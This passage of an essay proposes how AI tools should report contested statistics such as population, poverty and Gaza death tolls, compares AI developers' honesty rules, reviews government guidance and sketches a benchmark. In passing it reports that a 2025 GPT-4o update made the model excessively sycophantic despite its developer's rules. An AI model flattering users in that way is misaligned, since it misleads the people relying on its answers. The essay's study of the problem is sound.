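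A simple rule would be to show a rival figure when using it would change the decision. Suppose health officials in Papua New Guinea have supplies for 11 million people and ask whether that is enough for the whole population in 2026. The table shows each published population figure projected to 2026 at the census's growth rate of 2.6% a year.

| Figure | Population in 2026 | Supplies for 11 million people |
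|---|---|---|
| Government estimate for 2022, 9.4 million | 10.4 million | Enough, with 0.6 million left over |
| 2024 census, 10.2 million | 10.7 million | Enough, with 0.3 million left over |
| WorldPop estimate for 2021, 11.8 million | 13.4 million | 2.4 million too few |
| Leaked estimate, 17 million, treated as a figure for 2022 | 18.8 million | 7.8 million too few |

The census and the WorldPop estimate lead to opposite answers, so the tool should show both. If the officials had supplies for 15 million people, there would be enough on either figure, and the tool could say so and cite only the census. The answer also depends on the date, because the census-based projection reaches 11.0 million by late 2027, and the supplies would then barely be enough even on this lower figure.

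The leaked estimate would change the decision too, but its producer never published the method. The rule should therefore also require that a rival figure have a traceable producer and a method that outsiders can read. Otherwise anyone could get a number into the answer by publishing an extreme one. The tool can still discuss the leaked estimate if the user asks about it.

"Is it enough?" has a yes-or-no answer, but if the officials ask how much to order, almost any rival estimate changes the answer slightly, so the tool needs a tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, it could leave out the government's old estimate, which is about 3% below the census-based figure, but would have to include WorldPop's, which is 25% above that figure. The officials should set the tolerance because they know the consequences of a shortage.

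The tool often will not know what the figure is for. It can ask, or it can check whether the rival figure would change a common use, such as a budget that pays a fixed amount per person. OpenAI's broader standard for omissions treats deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as a form of lying. The WorldPop estimate changes a person's understanding of Papua New Guinea even when there are supplies for 15 million people. A tool could meet both standards by adding a clause such as "higher estimates exist, but the supplies would still be enough", and giving the rival figure in full only when the decision depends on it.

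### A short answer on poverty in India

The two sample answers below are also proposals, and nobody has tried them with officials. The first responds to a question about the share of Indians in extreme poverty in 2022–23.

> The World Bank estimates that 5.3% of Indians lived in extreme poverty in 2022–23, consuming less than $3.00 a day at 2021 purchasing power parity (June 2025 edition). Its earlier figure of 2.3% for the same year used a lower poverty line, so the two figures do not show a rise in poverty.

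| Part of the answer | What it does |
|---|---|
| "The World Bank estimates" | Names the producer and the kind of number |
| "5.3% of Indians" | Gives the value and its base, the whole population |
| "in 2022–23" | Gives the reference period |
| "less than $3.00 a day at 2021 purchasing power parity" | Defines the indicator |
| "June 2025 edition" | Gives the vintage |
| "Its earlier figure of 2.3%" | Identifies the rival that the user is most likely to meet |
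| "used a lower poverty line" | Explains the difference and rules out a false trend |

The rival estimate passes the test for inclusion. A programme that paid a fixed sum to every extremely poor person would have to reach about 75 million people if the extreme poverty rate were 5.3%, but only about 33 million if it were 2.3%.

The answer leaves out the sampling error because it is tiny. It also leaves out Himanshu's objection to comparing India's surveys because that mainly concerns the fall in poverty since 2011–12, though an answer about the fall would need to include it. If someone asks for the latest rate, the tool should give 2.6% for 2023, with the same definition.

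### A fuller answer on deaths in Gaza

The second specimen answers the question of how many people had died in the war in Gaza by 5 January 2025. It is longer because the figures are of different kinds and the dispute is more serious.

> About 75,200 people died violently in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 5 January 2025, according to a survey of 2,000 households that Spagat and colleagues published in 2026. The 95% confidence interval, 63,600 to 86,800, covers only sampling error, and interviewers could not enter three of Gaza's five governorates, although they interviewed people who had fled from them. The Gaza Ministry of Health, part of the Hamas-run government, recorded 49,090 deaths for the same period in the version of its count that the researchers used, 35% below the survey's estimate. The ministry's count leaves out people still under rubble and those whose families buried them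 without registering the death. Critics argue that Hamas benefits from a high toll and that some of the ministry's records lack valid identification. The survey did not use those records, and its estimate suggests that the ministry's total was too low. Neither figure shows how many of the dead were fighters. The survey estimated about 8,540 additional deaths from causes such as disease and hunger over the same period, beyond the number expected without the war. The 75,200 does not include these.

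| Part of the answer | What it does |
|---|---|
| First sentence | Gives the preferred figure with its indicator, period, producer and vintage |
| The interval and the limits of the survey | Separate the error that the researchers could calculate from the problems that the interval leaves out |
| The ministry's 49,090 | Gives the official figure, which other people in the discussion will be using |
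| "in the version of its count that the researchers used" | Warns that the ministry has added earlier deaths over time |
| "35% below the survey's estimate" | States the base, so that nobody calls the estimate 35% higher |
| The critics' argument and the survey's bearing on it | Say who disputes the count and what evidence answers them |
| "how many of the dead were fighters" | Identifies a question that neither source can settle |
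| Last paragraph | Stops the user from adding unlike deaths together or applying the figures to a later date |

An agency planning support for bereaved families would prepare for about 26,000 fewer deaths if it used the ministry's count, so the tool should report both figures. It should leave out the estimate of 64,260 from overlapping lists unless the user asks for other evidence of an undercount, because that estimate ends in June 2024 and a hurried reader could mistake it for a third figure for the same period.

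If there is room for only two sentences, the tool should keep the first sentence and can add the interval to it in brackets. The second sentence should give the ministry's count and explain that it covers only recorded deaths.

### What AI developers' rules already require

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish rules on honesty and contested topics. The table compares OpenAI's October 2025 text with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated its rules on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

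| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Space for rival views | In proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them | Several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus |
| Official sources | Evidence from reliable sources, with emphasis on the best-supported position | Confidence that follows the evidence, even against official scientific or government bodies |
| Omissions | Deliberately withholding material information is a form of lying | A weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger one not to deceive, including by selective emphasis |
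| Caveats | No excessive qualification where there is no valid opposing view | No excessive caveats, but no deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy |
| Who can change the default | Developers and users, within limits | Businesses that build products on Claude, within limits |

Both sets of rules support giving the Gaza survey more prominence than the ministry's count. Anthropic's rules support this more directly because their rule on official bodies covers exactly this situation. Anthropic also warns against creating false impressions through technically true statements, and answering "2.3%" to a question about poverty in India without mentioning the poverty line would do that.

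The last row of the table creates a problem for government users. A ministry could set up a chatbot that gives only the ministry's own statistics, and its users might never learn of an independent estimate. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses and turn off balanced perspectives, for debate practice for example, but does not let them make Claude give users false information that could deceive them.

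An example in OpenAI's rules suggests a remedy. If a developer has told a model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles, the model should give the distance in kilometres and mention that it cannot answer in miles. A ministry's chatbot could similarly say that it reports only official figures, so an adviser would at least know to look elsewhere for competing figures.

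Publishing a rule does not ensure that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's rules prohibited this. OpenAI has since measured compliance more broadly, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) reported in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that GPT-4o complied with the rules on 72% of test prompts and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

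These percentages are weak evidence of how AI models report official statistics. The 596 prompts covered 225 parts of the rules, an average of fewer than three each. OpenAI also tested its own models and used another of them, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade the answers. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts do not reflect how often each situation arises.

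### What governments tell their own staff

The United States regulates the language models that its government buys. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, told federal agencies to put two principles into their contracts. His memo implements an executive order by President Trump. The truth-seeking principle requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", and the ideological neutrality principle requires them to be nonpartisan. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) set out the principles in its procurement guidance in May.

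The truth-seeking principle applies to a contested statistic, but agencies do not have to ask for much evidence that a model follows it. They must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. Anything more specific is optional, including how a model responds to contradictory information, how it scores on ambiguous questions, and whether the product can cite its sources. An agency that buys a tool for policy analysis could require all three in the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

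Lawfare argues that models have no mechanism for determining whether an analysis is accurate, and that it is unclear how the budget office expects them to do so. That underestimates current systems, which can look up a value in the producer's database and compare it with a draft. But checking a value does not show which of two properly sourced death tolls is the better estimate, and the memo gives agencies no method for deciding.

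British guidance covers analysis more fully than AI. *The AQuA Book* (short for Analytical Quality Assurance), from the Government Analysis Function, explains how to produce sound analysis and is for the people who commission it as well as for analysts. A civil servant who worked on the 2025 revision described its aims in the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025) as including transparency about assumptions and uncertainty. An adviser who pastes a chatbot's figure into a briefing could reasonably apply the same standard to that figure.

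AI guidance for British government statisticians is still under development. In *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics*, Lester describes a steering group set up at the beginning of 2026, whose tasks include finding gaps in the guidance. A second group is reviewing what already exists and collecting examples of successes and mistakes. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* says that AI should strengthen professional judgement without replacing it. That is sensible, but an analyst can judge a figure only if the tool reports where it came from. The nine requirements would give the reviewers specific proposals to accept, change or reject.

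### Objections

Many officials will read the number and skip the rest. The experiments on communicating uncertainty partly support this, since readers hardly noticed when researchers doubled the width of a range. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep answers short. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to one of its models would reduce unnecessary caveats.

Much of the required information can go into the sentence that contains the number, where it is harder to miss than in a footnote. For example, "lived on less than $3.00 a day" defines extreme poverty and takes no longer to read than a warning that definitions vary. Tools should drop generic warnings such as "figures may differ between sources", which give the user no useful information and, judging by the experiments, may reduce trust more than a range does. Defining the figure in the sentence won't help when someone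 copies only "5.3%" into a slide. Software could copy the definition and source along with the number, but nobody has shown that people would keep them.

A second complaint is that decision-makers need one number. They usually need one decision, which is different. The officials in Papua New Guinea have to order a single quantity, but they can choose it sensibly only if they know about both population figures. Suppose that either the census or the WorldPop estimate is right. Let *p* be the probability that it is WorldPop's, *s* the harm from leaving one person without supplies, and *w* the cost of one unused set. Ordering for the higher population is worthwhile if

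*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *w*, or *p* > *w* ÷ (*s* + *w*)

If a shortage is four times as harmful as waste, the officials should order for 13.4 million people when they think the higher estimate has more than a 20% chance of being right, even if they consider the census more likely to be correct. The tool can do the arithmetic, but the officials have to judge how harmful a shortage would be. When a law specifies which figure to use, the tool should report that figure first.

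Listing rival figures can also create false balance by making a weak figure look as good as a strong one. This is a danger for tools trained to be even-handed. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic trains Claude to treat competing political viewpoints with equal depth. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that answers on political topics should be comprehensive, accurate and balanced. Equal depth would mislead for the two surveys of violent deaths in Iraq, because most later reviewers trust the lower estimate more, though it may suit a debate about tax rates. OpenAI's standard of attention in proportion to evidence works better for figures. A tool following it would lead with 151,000, mention 601,000 briefly, and explain why reviewers doubted the higher figure.

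The hardest objection to answer is that a tool takes a political side when it ranks producers of statistics. Refusing to rank does not avoid the problem, since a tool that always puts the government's figure first favours the government. The OECD argues that every model contains value judgements about what to highlight, simplify and omit. It is fairer to rank the figures for each question by criteria that users can read, such as coverage, published methods and independent support. For Gaza, the household survey would then come first for violent deaths up to January 2025, and the ministry's figure would come first for last month's recorded deaths.

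Some choices, such as where to set a poverty line, remain political whatever the criteria, and a tool should leave them to the user. Government contracts could also put pressure on suppliers. Vought wants agencies to be able to end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct violations of the two principles, so a supplier might hesitate to rank an independent estimate above an official one that the administration favours. No one has documented this happening. Publishing the ranking criteria before a dispute arises would make such pressure easier to resist.

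### A proposed test

Existing tests do not score how a tool handles disagreement over a figure, which a test of contested figures would have to do. The question types below are proposals, with examples from the disputes over population, GDP, poverty and war deaths.

| Type of question | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures are right | Extreme poverty in India in 2022–23 | Defines the poverty line |
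| At least one figure is wrong | Papua New Guinea's population | Gives both figures and weighs the evidence |
| Several vintages | US growth in the second quarter of 2025 | Gives the latest vintage, or the one the user asked for |
| Series break | India's nominal growth in April–June 2026 | Uses two totals from the same vintage |
| Percentage with an unclear base | The undercount of deaths in Gaza | States the base |
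| Decision with a threshold | Supplies for 11 million people, then for 15 million | Shows the rival in full only in the first case |
| Untraceable number | A made-up statistic on a website set up for the test | Declines to repeat it as a fact |
| No dispute | Last month's US unemployment rate | Answers briefly, without needless caveats |

The last type matters because a tool could otherwise score well by attaching every possible warning to every number. For the other types, the score would be

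score = requirements met ÷ requirements that apply

with a score of zero for a wrong value. A question about Papua New Guinea's population in 2021 might involve five requirements: the producer, the vintage, the kind of number, the interval and the dispute. A bare "11.8 million" would meet none of them. An answer that credited the National Statistical Office, called the figure a model estimate and mentioned the lower census count would meet three.

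People would have to write the answer key and grade a sample by hand. Software could grade the rest, using a method that Guo and Wolfe have already tried. They wrote a short marking guide for each prompt and checked that grading with the guides matched human reviewers' verdicts on sample answers. A model then graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and only a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. A test of rival companies' tools should use grading models from more than one company.

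Each question needs repeating, because a tool can give a good answer on one day and a poor one on the next. If a tool omits something important in one answer out of ten, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − 0.9^*n*

which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. Full Fact has already shown that daily repetition is practical. It scores chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, and its measure of consistency covers questions asked in different ways as well as at different times. The results should include each tool's worst answer along with its average, since an adviser will usually ask only once. OpenAI used a similarly strict measure for its o3-pro model in 2025, counting a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts.

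To check for bias, testers would ask each question in a neutral form and in two forms that favour opposite sides. One version might ask how far Hamas has inflated the death toll in Gaza, and another how many deaths the official count is hiding. The tone of the answers could differ, but the figures, intervals and description of the dispute should stay the same. OpenAI already requires, in principle, that the factual parts of an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question. Vought lists paired prompts on political topics, and comparisons across languages, among the evidence agencies may request. Some questions should also contain a false premise, such as "Why did extreme poverty in India more than double from 2.3% to 5.3%?"

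A variant could test whether a tool judges studies by their methods or by their producers' reputations. Testers would describe two invented studies, then swap the names of the organisations that carried them out. The organisations would have to be invented too, because a real producer's record of independence is legitimate evidence. OpenAI's rules include a similar case, in which a mathematical proof should receive the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

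Asking forty questions in three wordings, 22 times per wording, would produce 2,640 answers per tool. Statistical agencies are well placed to write the questions, and USAFacts has proposed that the agencies define a good AI answer, publish test sets and tell developers about discrepancies. If the agencies published every question, developers could train their models on the answers, so the agencies should keep some questions secret. They would also have to update the answer key whenever a producer revised a figure.

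Even a tool with a perfect score might not improve decisions, because the test would measure its answers and not what people do with them. Finding out would take an experiment with officials. One group would receive only "10.7 million" as Papua New Guinea's population in 2026, and another would receive the census-based and WorldPop figures with a short explanation. Both groups would then decide how many supplies to order. Researchers could compare the orders, the time each group took, and how many people in the second group remembered a week later that they had seen two figures.
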